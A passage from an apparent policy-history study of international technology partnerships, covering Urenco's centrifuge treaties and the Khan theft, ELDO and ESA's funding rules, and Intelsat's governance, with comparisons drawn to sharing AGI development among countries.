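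Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with the technology, and in March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop it together. The first plants, at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England, were to have a combined capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, according to a British statement in Hansard (1969), the record of Parliament. Separative work measures the effort needed to enrich uranium, and 350 tonnes a year would supply about three large power reactors.

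The treaty, which Parliament received as the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), separated business from security. Joint companies would build the plants, make the centrifuges and sell enrichment commercially. Each government, or a company it chose, had the right to an equal stake. Above the companies stood a Joint Committee with one representative from each government, and it could decide only by unanimous vote. Its decisions covered:

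- safeguards, secrecy and security procedures
- any transfer of centrifuge information, equipment or material outside the three countries, including licences
- the ownership structure of the companies and the location of major plants
- research programmes that the three governments funded jointly

The committee could issue directives that the companies had to obey. Managers could look for customers without asking the three governments about every decision, but any one government could block a sensitive export. This protection also meant that a political dispute in one country could hold up business for all three.

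The treaty also tried to prevent the kind of competition that undermined Eurochemic. No member could exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government had to offer any new commercial research programme to the joint companies first. If they did not accept within four months, the government could go ahead, but it had to offer them the results before using them itself. In return, the companies had to do their best to fill every order from the three countries, even if this meant building new capacity, and they could not refuse an order if the customer's country agreed to cover any missing finance. This gave members less reason to want their own plants as insurance.

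The companies could not produce weapons-grade uranium for use in nuclear weapons, and the governments promised not to help any state without such weapons to acquire them. No member could give notice to leave until the treaty had been in force for ten years. After a withdrawal, the rules on secrecy, safeguards and peaceful use would continue until the governments agreed on replacements. CERN did not need such a clause, because a departing member could take away only published knowledge.

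### Centrifuges that their users may not inspect

As Urenco grew, its governments let other countries use the technology without giving them the designs. In 1992 they signed a framework agreement with the United States for an enrichment plant, which opened in New Mexico in 2010. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) includes the agreement's preamble.

France's state-owned nuclear company, Areva, wanted to replace an old diffusion plant and chose Urenco's centrifuges, although the two companies competed for customers. They put the development and manufacture of centrifuges into a joint venture, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Both would buy centrifuges from ETC and continue to compete in selling enriched uranium.

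The four governments set the conditions in a treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005, reprinted in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). They supervise ETC through a committee that again decides unanimously, and they must ensure that nobody gains access to classified information by owning shares in ETC. Areva could own half of ETC and buy as many centrifuges as it certified it needed, but its shares gave it no right to see how the centrifuges worked. People in the industry call this a "black box" arrangement. Although France already had nuclear weapons, it also accepted IAEA safeguards on its centrifuge plants and promised that they would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

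Most joint ventures give an owner access to the technology it has paid for. The Cardiff treaty shows that a state can instead receive a share of the income and a supply of machines without learning the design. This arrangement depends on law and inspection as well as engineering, since a government that seized a plant could take a centrifuge apart. It also leaves the user dependent on the supplier. France could accept that because its partners were close allies and a treaty forbade ETC to discriminate between customers in the four countries, but a rival of the supplier might not.

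### The Khan theft

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. According to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance, and went back many times with his employers' consent. His security check had been light. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that Khan filled in a questionnaire, said he planned to become Dutch and falsely listed his South African wife as a Dutch citizen.

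A misunderstanding over Khan's clearance let him work on secret Urenco documents, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair. He spent sixteen days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo, and his employers allowed him to take documents home. In mid-1975 he asked FDO's photographer, Frits Veerman, to photograph centrifuge drawings at his house, according to a Dutch government review published by Officiële bekendmakingen. Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project that year and returned to Pakistan in December. He took stolen blueprints with him, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history organisation.

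Khan also knew which companies made the centrifuge parts. Pakistan went on to buy inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that drives the motors, and 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. Khan kept writing to Urenco staff and contractors for more information. The designs later spread beyond Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reported that inspectors had found an extensive programme in Iran based on Urenco designs, and diplomats told the newspaper of similar equipment in Libya.

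Historians still disagree about Khan's intentions. *Part 1* finds no sign in the British file that he joined FDO to spy, and suggests that India's nuclear test of May 1974 may have changed his mind. But it rests on that one file and warns against relying on it alone. The Carnegie chronology reports that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started, because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his job. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal overturned the sentence. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a history of Dutch nuclear energy, notes that officials reported internally in July 1979 that he had obtained parts of an advanced centrifuge design, but that the public report omitted this. The government released the internal report, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), only after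 parliament requested it.

Urenco's rules would have kept Khan out if anyone had applied them. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the British Parliament in December 1979 that citizens of other countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express consent. Nobody had asked for it in Khan's case. Lamont also said that the Dutch had not reported the breach until long afterwards and had given no satisfactory explanation (Hansard 1979). The three governments had agreed on common minimum standards but left each country to enforce them. After the scandal, the committee judged the rules adequate in principle and arranged for regular reports on whether each country was following them.

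The delay may have done as much harm as the original breach. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who raised the case, argued that an earlier warning might have led Britain to ask why Pakistan wanted special inverters. Britain did not begin to control their export until November 1978, nearly three years after Khan left the Netherlands.

The case supports the worry that in a joint venture, one partner's weak security can expose another's secrets. Khan could read German designs at a Dutch site because the partners were pooling their work, so a weakness in Dutch security exposed both countries' secrets. More partners usually mean more sites, contractors and people with access. Unanimity in the committee did not protect documents that a subcontractor had already handed over.

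Separate national programmes might also have failed to keep the secret. Khan worked for a Dutch firm under Dutch security, and he could probably have reached Dutch designs even if Urenco had never existed. The American wartime bomb project lost secrets to Soviet spies despite heavy army security. Pakistan also did not depend entirely on the theft. Union Carbide had expected a determined country to succeed without stolen designs, only more slowly. After Khan returned, Pakistan still had to buy components and learn to build the machines, which gave exporting countries several years to interfere. By contrast, a thief who copied an AI model's weights could run it on suitable computers at once.

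### How the four compare

| Body | Openness | Commercial stake | Loyalty of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Publishes its results | None in its main work | Members built their leading accelerators together |
| Euratom | Shared research and common supply rules | National reactor industries competed | Members put their own reactors first |
| Eurochemic | Shared its technology among members | Meant to found a joint industry | France and Germany turned to their own plants |
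| Urenco | Keeps designs secret, even from some who use them | Sells enrichment for profit | The treaty restricts competing centrifuge work |

CERN publishes its research and Urenco keeps its technology classified, yet both have lasted, so openness seems to matter less than what a member could gain by working alone. A CERN member that built its own accelerator would have paid far more for results it could already read. But a country that had learned reprocessing at Eurochemic could build a larger plant and keep the profits. Urenco's founders had a similar incentive to work alone, which they countered with equal stakes, a promise to supply each member's customers and a ban on competing commercial work.

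Urenco also had advantages that did not come from the terms of its treaty. Three governments can reach agreement more easily than thirteen, and centrifuges were much cheaper to run than the diffusion plants they competed with. Eurochemic's plant was so small that it might have lost its customers to larger plants even if France and Germany had stayed.

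## European launchers and the European Space Agency, 1962 to the present

Unlike Eurochemic, which built a working plant, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) never put a satellite into orbit. Six European governments and Australia agreed to create ELDO in 1962, and it spent almost four times its original budget on its rocket before its members wound it up in 1973. Most of those members then helped to found the European Space Agency (ESA), which has built successful launchers since 1979. ESA also shares out its contracts by country, so dividing the work among members cannot alone explain ELDO's failure.

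### ELDO and the Europa rocket

ELDO began with Blue Streak, a British missile. Britain cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960, partly because its liquid fuel left it vulnerable to attack. Harold Macmillan's government then offered it to Europe as the first stage of a satellite launcher. According to *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994), Macmillan hoped to avoid wasting the money already spent, keep British rocket expertise alive and show that Britain would be a reliable partner in the Common Market.

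Britain supplied the first stage of the new rocket, Europa, while France built the second and West Germany the third. Italy provided the test satellite, Belgium a guidance station and the Netherlands the radio links that carried flight data. Australia provided the launch site at Woomera. Each government managed its own part and placed the contracts with its own industry, and ELDO's staff had very little power over the design or the money.

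In December 1961, Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped to found CERN, warned that it would be hard to match three stages and a satellite from four countries, and that the rocket would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Politicians and experts were each divided among themselves over the plan, so Krige rejects the simple story that the politicians overruled the experts.

ELDO made 11 launches between 1964 and 1971, seven of them with only part of the rocket, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*.

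| Date | Working stages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1966 (five flights) | British | Four successes, one failure |
| 1967 (two flights) | British and French | Both failed |
| November 1968 | All three | Third stage exploded |
| July 1969 | All three | Third-stage engine did not start |
| June 1970 | All three | Nose cover did not separate |
| November 1971 | Europa II, with a fourth stage | Exploded after two and a half minutes |

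Britain and Italy pulled out of the project in 1969, and France and Germany paid for 90 per cent of Europa II, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info. The rocket flew only once, from Kourou in French Guiana.

The committee that investigated the explosion wrote a scathing report. According to Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang*, the committee concluded that the problem came from how the countries had joined the parts rather than from the parts themselves. An eyewitness account that Krige cites suggests how this happened. The countries shipped their stages to Kourou separately, each with its own team of engineers, and each team had written its own computer programs to monitor its stage.

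ELDO had also planned a larger rocket, Europa III. In January 1972 President Nixon announced that the American Space Shuttle would fly every week from 1978 at a very low price, and in December European ministers agreed to abandon Europa III. Krige thinks the explosions were only part of the reason ELDO ended. ELDO was to work on a "space tug", a vehicle for moving between orbits, but the United States had decided not to build it with Europe. Britain wanted a single European space agency, and France had decided to take charge of a new launcher itself.

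### ESRO

The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) officially began in 1964, the same year as ELDO, with ten member governments. It launched scientific satellites, with considerable success after a shaky start. National institutes built the instruments, companies built the spacecraft, and ESRO's own engineers coordinated the teams and supervised the assembly. ELDO lacked such a central technical staff. ESRO also had an easier task, since American rockets put its satellites into orbit.

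Governments funded both organisations, unlike their commercial counterpart Intelsat, which sold satellite communications. Britain, then in a dispute over CERN's rising costs, insisted on firm spending limits for ESRO. The founders capped spending at about $306 million for the first eight years. Within that cap, the Council had to agree unanimously on a limit for each three-year period, and then adopted annual budgets by a two-thirds majority.

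ESRO also had a geographic return rule for its contracts, which members called "just return". But by the mid-1960s French firms were winning about twice France's proportionate share, Italian firms about three-quarters of Italy's, and Spanish and Danish firms less than half of theirs. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. In 1968 Italy refused to pay for two satellites that had gone far over budget and gave Italian industry very little work. Krige traces ESA's optional programmes to this refusal.

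The scientists had meanwhile weakened their own position by insisting that ESRO employ few scientists, because they feared a strong central staff would dominate the universities. The engineers who staffed it had no research of their own to defend, and they welcomed the chance to work on communications satellites instead. France and Belgium also wanted less joint science. Within two decades science had fallen to about a tenth of the budget.

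### Ariane and the package deals

The members disagreed most about launchers. Britain saw no commercial case for a European rocket and preferred to use American ones. France did not trust the United States to launch satellites that would compete with American ones. At the end of 1970 France threatened to leave ESRO unless its partners accepted a European launcher. Britain, Switzerland and Sweden said they would threaten to leave too, which would have ended the joint effort.

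Ministers settled the dispute in two package deals, in 1971 and 1973. Each country would pay for the projects it wanted, and the country that most wanted an expensive project would pay most of its cost and manage it.

France used this arrangement for Ariane. In December 1972 it offered to provide most of the money and bear the risks of development, and asked its partners for 40 per cent of the cost. In return, it would be the prime contractor, responsible for the whole rocket. On the eve of the decisive conference in July 1973, countries had pledged only 27 per cent of the funding. The Belgian minister Charles Hanin worked to bring the nine other ministers into a wider deal, and the ministers voted at dawn. The deal combined Ariane with Spacelab (a German-led laboratory for the Space Shuttle), a maritime communications satellite and the new space agency.

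Geographic return also applied to Ariane's contracts, so the work was spread across Europe, much as it had been for Europa. But France now had the authority to make the parts fit together. The first Ariane flew successfully on 24 December 1979. Nine of the 11 flights of Ariane 1 succeeded, as did 113 of the 116 flights of Ariane 4 between 1988 and 2003.

French management was probably the main improvement, though France also benefited from ELDO's work. France's space agency, CNES, had gained experience on Europa, and Ariane's first stage was based on the one planned for Europa III. The arrangement required a government willing to pay more than half the cost and partners willing to follow its lead.

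### What the ESA Convention took from each

ESA's founding members signed its Convention on 30 May 1975. According to the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's parliament, the agency began work the next day, although the Convention did not take legal effect until France ratified it in October 1980.

ESA took over ESRO's headquarters in Paris, its engineering centre in the Netherlands and its mission control centre in Germany. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) also follows ESRO in giving each member one vote, requiring unanimity on long-term spending and tying contracts to members' contributions.

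ESA took over the task of developing launchers from ELDO. Its Convention requires it to prefer rockets developed in Europe unless they are at an unreasonable disadvantage in cost, reliability or suitability. ESA dropped ELDO's system of national management. Its Director General awards most contracts directly, and the agency owns the products of its optional programmes on behalf of the states that pay for them.

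### Compulsory science and optional programmes

Every member must pay for ESA's science programme and for basic activities such as technological research and studies of future projects. The science programme is compulsory because the founders feared that too few countries would otherwise pay for it. Contributions depend on national income, and no country has to pay more than 25 per cent of the total. The Council sets five years of funding by unanimous vote, so any member can block an increase, but none can stop paying once the Council has agreed.

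Most other projects are optional, including launchers and crewed spaceflight. The Convention sets out how one begins and how a country can leave it:

1. A majority of all members accepts the project as an ESA programme.
2. A member that does not want to take part must say so within three months. Otherwise it is included.
3. The participants agree on the phases, the expected cost and each country's share. Shares follow national income unless all participants decide otherwise.
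4. Only participants vote on matters that concern the programme alone. To begin a new phase, two-thirds of them must agree, and they must also provide two-thirds of the money.
5. If the cost rises more than 20 per cent above the agreed amount, any participant may leave. It must still pay its share of spending already approved for the current phase.

The fourth rule combines equal and weighted voting. A country that pays more than a third of the cost can block a new phase alone, but it cannot start one without the support of most of its partners.

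Ministers' pledges in Bremen in November 2025 show how much members' choices differ. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), Germany promised 885 million euros for human and robotic exploration, Italy 835 million and France 342 million, while Romania promised nothing. The total came to almost 3 billion euros, about 800 million less than the programme's planned budget. By contrast, the first phase of a new Earth observation programme for security and resilience needed 100 million euros and attracted 167 million, a third of it from Poland. Spain alone is paying for a 325-million-euro part of the same programme. That part is in effect a national project that uses ESA's staff and procedures.

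This flexibility lets a country reduce its role without leaving. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reports that Britain made one of the heaviest cuts to its contribution at the Bremen meeting, but it is still a member and votes on the science programme. But a programme may start each budget period without knowing how much money it will have.

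### How geographic return works

ESA measures geographic return with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of the value of contracts divided by its share of the contributions. A coefficient of 1 means that the country's industry has received contracts in proportion to its contribution. The Council weights contracts by their technological interest, so that a country cannot be compensated with routine work alone. If building work had a weight of 0.5, for example, a building contract worth 20 million euros would count as 10 million.

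The following example uses invented figures and leaves out the weights. Members pay ESA 1,000 million euros. ESA spends 800 million on contracts with their firms and the rest on its staff and other costs. Country A pays 100 million, or 10 per cent of the contributions, and its firms win contracts worth 56 million, or 7 per cent of the total:

Return coefficient = 7% ÷ 10% = 0.7

The Convention set a minimum of 0.8 for the first three years and let the Council revise it later, but never below 0.8. Country A's firms would therefore need contracts worth at least 64 million euros.

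Suppose ESA plans to buy an antenna from a firm in country B for 20 million euros. A firm in country A can make the same antenna for 25 million. If ESA switches to that firm, country A's contracts rise to 81 million out of a new total of 805 million, and its coefficient rises to about 1. The members share the extra 5 million. Country A pays only half a million of it, and its industry gains 25 million in work.

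This is why a government may defend a rule that makes the whole programme more expensive. If ESA made ten such switches for different countries, the bill would rise by 50 million euros, and each government would help pay for the others' expensive suppliers. Prices may rise even without a switch, because a firm that knows ESA must spend money in its country has less reason to bid low.

ESA's Convention calls for a formal review every three years. If a country is below the minimum, the Director General must propose a way to correct this within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, the next proposals must put the correction ahead of those rules.

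### Objections and recent changes

Critics want ESA to abolish geographic return. Besides the extra cost, they can point out that spreading work among more firms creates more connections between parts to manage, which is where Europa's problems arose. The Convention provides for free competitive bidding except where this would be incompatible with ESA's other industrial aims, an exception that recognises that the two can conflict. Pressure on the policy has grown since the American company SpaceX took the lead in the launch market with frequent flights of reusable rockets.

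Josef Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, has replied that geographic return is "a very fundamental rule" with strong support among the members, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. The history of ESRO supports this view, because the countries that threatened to leave or refused to pay were those whose industries did badly. The rule matters even more in optional programmes, where a disappointed government can pledge less next time. But ESA has never tried to raise money without geographic return, so nobody knows how much its members would pay if their industries had no guaranteed share.

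ESA has chosen to loosen its geographic return rule. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* describes a policy called "fair return", planned to start in 2026. The main contractor chooses the best team it can find, whatever the firms' nationality, and ESA can later ask for different subcontractors if the distribution of work among member states needs correcting. ESA planned to try this in the European Launcher Challenge, a programme to support new rockets. The change should encourage better first bids, but replacing a subcontractor after the team has formed could cause delays and bring back some of the cost the policy is meant to avoid.

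Members have agreed to pay more despite the dispute. At Bremen they committed a record 22.3 billion euros over three years, 31 per cent more than in 2022, or 17 per cent more after inflation (ESA, 2025). They raised the science budget by 3.5 per cent a year above inflation. They also gave ESA a clear mandate to use space for "non-aggressive defence purposes", although its Convention limits it to peaceful ones. ESA's budget for 2026 is 8.26 billion euros. About two-thirds comes from its member states and 23.4 per cent from the European Union (Forrester, 2026, *ESA*).

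ESA's head, Josef Aschbacher, has proposed spending about 10 billion euros over ten years so that Europe can launch its own astronauts, according to LB.ua's *Голова Європейського космічного агентства пропонує інвестувати 10 млрд в автономні польоти астронавтів* (2026). He estimates that buying the flights abroad would cost about 5 billion euros, but says that foreign companies would then decide the price and whether seats were available. ESA scheduled a ministerial meeting in Rome for 15 December 2026 to consider its next steps in exploration and space transport.

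## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) owned and ran a global network of communications satellites from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. The United States led it, and most of the European governments that were struggling to build a joint rocket at the time also bought shares. Intelsat carried telephone calls and television between continents, charged for the service and paid its members a return on their investment. Members' votes were proportional to their ownership shares, so one American company held a majority at first.

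### Why the United States shared its lead

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. It launched the first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union launched one, and in 1964 no Western European country could put a satellite into orbit on its own. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), written by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, finds that the US government committed itself to an international system without much pressure from other countries and before it had a serious plan for how the system would work.

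The United States wanted a global satellite system partly for prestige. The Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, and two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. He accepted two of their suggestions, a moon landing and a global satellite system. The US government also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and to draw them away from both communism and their former colonial rulers. Imposing a network on these countries would have been a poor way to do this.

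The government also wanted to forestall AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States. In 1960 AT&T told the American regulator that it planned its own global satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so the system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. Most of the paying traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve anyone else. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same point on the equator. These needed simpler ground stations, which suited poor countries and the American armed forces.

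In 1962 Congress passed a law that created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that would represent the United States in a global satellite system. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the rest. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. According to its fifteenth-anniversary booklet (Comsat 1978), the company raised about $196 million when it sold its shares in June 1964.

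Foreign governments still had some bargaining power. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and each country controlled what anyone built on its soil. The system also needed radio frequencies, which an international conference allocated with one vote per country.

### What the allies gained

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc to get the best terms they could. The United States insisted that Canada, Australia and Japan take part as a counterweight. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand equal votes.

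The resulting treaty and its companion contract, both in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave members four main benefits besides a vote:

- They could use the satellites, and could build and own the ground stations in their own countries.
- They received a return on their capital, which came out of the charges that users paid.
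- They could use inventions from the joint work without paying royalties, though only to make equipment for the joint system.
- Their companies could bid for contracts.

The contract rule was much weaker than ESA's rule of geographic return. Comsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread work among members, roughly in proportion to their shares, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. A country with an uncompetitive space industry could therefore pay for years without winning a contract. But membership cost far less than membership of ELDO, and it gave a country a working service within a few years. The founders expected the system to cost 200 million dollars, of which Britain's share was 16.8 million, and no member had to contribute beyond that estimate.

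### The interim agreements of 1964

The treaty opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and took effect the same day, since only two governments had to sign it. Each government then signed the companion contract itself or chose a telecommunications body to sign it. Britain's signatory was the Postmaster General, and the American one was Comsat.

Each signatory had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii.

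| Member | Quota and votes (per cent) | Share of 200 million dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 | 122.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| France | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Each founder's quota would shrink in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total. New members could therefore reduce Comsat's quota from 61.0 per cent to no less than about 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83). MacAskill and Hadshar give the American quota as 60.1 per cent, apparently by swapping two digits, and with that figure Comsat could have lost its majority.

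A committee of the larger signatories and groups of smaller ones governed the system. It had to seek unanimity first, and according to MacAskill and Hadshar it usually succeeded. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so Comsat could win alone. However, a meeting was valid only if members other than Comsat, together holding at least 8.5 votes, attended.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes on top of Comsat's. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charges for using the system and Comsat's fee as manager. The other members had only 39 votes, so they could not pass such a decision without Comsat. Comsat needed at least four votes from Europe, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5.

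Europe could block a decision only if it stayed almost completely united. Its members held 30.5 votes, and they needed more than 26.5 to deny Comsat the 12.5 it required beyond its own. If Britain, France or West Germany sided with Comsat, the block failed. The United States also obtained a way around a united Europe. If the committee had not decided within sixty days on the satellites for the first global network, or on a budget item, contract or launch for the early stages, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many at the start, but once newcomers had reduced the three countries' quotas, Comsat needed at least one more partner.

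Comsat also managed the system. It designed the programme, chose contractors and signed the contracts, though it had to follow the committee's policies and get its approval for any contract above $500,000. Comsat was therefore the largest owner, the largest voter and the manager, and it also answered to private shareholders. It had ordered the first satellite from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before the other members signed anything.

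European governments accepted these terms because they were temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference to consider them. Both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then, leaving Europe in a better bargaining position. The American negotiators mainly wanted control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and would accept less influence later.

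### From Early Bird to global coverage

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit over the Atlantic in April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls at a time or one television channel, and five countries had access to it. The founders had aimed to cover most of the world by late 1967 but did not do so until 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Comsat reported in its anniversary booklet that Intelsat had grown from eleven members to more than a hundred. By then, a single satellite could carry 6,000 calls as well as television, and satellites carried about two-thirds of communications across the oceans. The price of a telephone call from New York to London had fallen from $12 before Early Bird to $5 or less. Comsat had an incentive to present these figures as its own achievement, and undersea cables were also improving during those years.

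The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so votes based on international calls would have given it very little influence. In 1968 it proposed an alternative, Intersputnik, in which each member would have one vote, and it founded the organization with eight allied states in 1971. Intersputnik's founding agreement calls it "an open international organization" and cites the same United Nations resolution on satellite communications as Intelsat's. Intersputnik remained far smaller than Intelsat, partly because a country that wanted to telephone the rest of the world needed to join the network that most of the world already used.

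### The definitive agreements of 1971

The conference on permanent arrangements opened in February 1969, and governments had hoped to put a new treaty into force by January 1970. They did not agree on a text until May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The treaty took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

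| | 1964 agreements | 1971 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of shares | Forecasts of telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Largest member's votes | 61.0 per cent at first | At most 40 per cent |
| Major decisions | Comsat and at least 12.5 more votes | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
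| Comparable bids | Spread the work by quota | Choose so as to encourage worldwide competition |

Under Intelsat's operating agreement, the organisation measured each signatory's use by the charges it owed over the previous six months. A country whose traffic grew faster than the others' had to invest more and gained votes. The American share fell as other countries used the system more, reaching roughly a quarter by the early 1980s.

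A board of about twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups of small users, replaced the committee. If a member was entitled to more than 40 per cent of the votes, the other governors divided the excess equally. With 40 per cent, Comsat could still prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. But a decision could also pass if all the governors but three agreed, whatever their shares, so Comsat now needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking it. Governments also gained an Assembly in which each had one vote, though it mostly dealt with general policy and made recommendations.

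Comsat kept its management contract for another six years, which gave Intelsat time to recruit its own staff without interrupting service. During that period, a Secretary General could watch Comsat's important contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company.

### The duty to consult about rival systems

The United States wanted the permanent treaty to keep Intelsat as the only international system. MacAskill and Hadshar write that the interim agreements had prohibited regional systems. The treaty's preamble expressed a wish for a single global system, but none of its articles prohibited others. American control of rockets was a stronger barrier to other systems. MacAskill and Hadshar write that a 1965 presidential directive banned launches of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States, and that Western European countries had no rocket of their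 own that could launch them.

The permanent treaty spelled out members' duties when they set up satellites outside the Intelsat system, and these duties depended on the satellite's purpose. Intelsat (1971) required a member planning a satellite for international public traffic to consult the Assembly first, to ensure that it would not interfere with Intelsat's satellites or cause the system "significant economic harm". The Assembly had six months to respond but could only make a recommendation. For domestic satellites, a member had to consult the board only about technical interference. The treaty did not apply to satellites used solely for national security.

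This was much looser than Urenco's ban on competing commercial work. An Intelsat member that consulted the Assembly and then ignored its advice would arguably still have met its obligations.

### Competition and privatisation

Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and American companies followed in 1974. That year France and West Germany launched Symphonie, an experimental satellite, on an American rocket. The United States had agreed to launch it only on the condition that they not use it commercially, which strengthened the French case for a European launcher, Ariane. Europe had Ariane from 1979, and its regional satellite organisation, Eutelsat, began service in the early 1980s.

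The United States then gave up on the single system too. American companies applied in 1983 to compete with Intelsat on international routes, and President Reagan allowed it the following year. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to such cables.

Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, which made competition harder to survive. When competitors forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this is why rich countries lost interest in supporting the organisation, and that the United States had less need to win over developing countries once the Cold War ended.

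In 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company but kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to supervise the company's public duties. The amended treaty, ITSO's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, includes a "Lifeline Connectivity Obligation" that requires the company to keep serving countries that depend on it.

### Why it worked

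MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept" that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. They argue that the United States and its allies both did better than if the United States had acted alone. They attribute the speed of the 1964 agreement, reached two years after the American law, to American urgency, the small number of negotiators and the decision to leave permanent terms for later. They also credit the project with steering the technology towards geostationary satellites, which reached countries that AT&T would probably have neglected. They propose Intelsat as a model for building AGI, but acknowledge several differences between the two technologies.

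Intelsat shows that a country with a commanding lead may choose to share. But the "strategic importance" of the technology was unusual, because the United States wanted prestige and influence and gained more of both by bringing other countries in. Each new member also made the network more useful to existing members, because they could call more places. By contrast, a military secret usually loses value to its owner when others learn it.

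The United States also kept rockets, the most dangerous part of the technology, out of the arrangement. A rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. Members did not share the cost of developing rockets, and the rule on sharing inventions excluded anything to do with them. The US armed forces built separate satellites for classified messages. Intelsat's members were therefore sharing a telephone relay, which posed little danger whoever controlled it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI would matter far more to the military, and suggest limiting full access to a few close allies. This would reduce the number of countries that had to be trusted, but the United States would still be sharing a technology with military uses, which it avoided at Intelsat.

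Intelsat also had customers from the start. People already paid for international calls, so governments could estimate the income before they invested, and telephone traffic gave them an accepted way to divide the shares. Later, members that used the system more paid more and got more votes, so they didn't have to renegotiate whenever their share of use changed. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the much larger profits from AGI to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. That may be true of countries that care mainly about income, but a country that fears domination by whoever controls the technology would also worry about the size of its partners' shares.

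American dominance was probably the main reason the allies accepted the 1964 terms. They could join, or wait years for satellites of their own. Once they had their own rockets and satellites, they stayed members but also built regional systems. In AI, the United States depends on companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives allies more reason to expect good terms and the United States more reason to offer them, but they concede that more equal partners might also bargain for longer.

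Intelsat provides better evidence about whether a leading country will keep a promise to give up control. In 1964 the United States agreed to renegotiate, and by 1973 it had accepted a limit on its votes and an end date for Comsat's management. But it had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and it had already made the early choices it cared about most. A country that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to make or keep such a promise.

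## The International Space Station and ITER, 1984 to the present

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, but Russia later joined the United States in building two machines that need parts from both countries. The International Space Station is an orbiting laboratory that has housed crews since November 2000. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, well over a decade behind its original schedule. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Both projects rely mainly on contributions in kind, and both have kept Russia as a partner since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

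### How Russia joined the station

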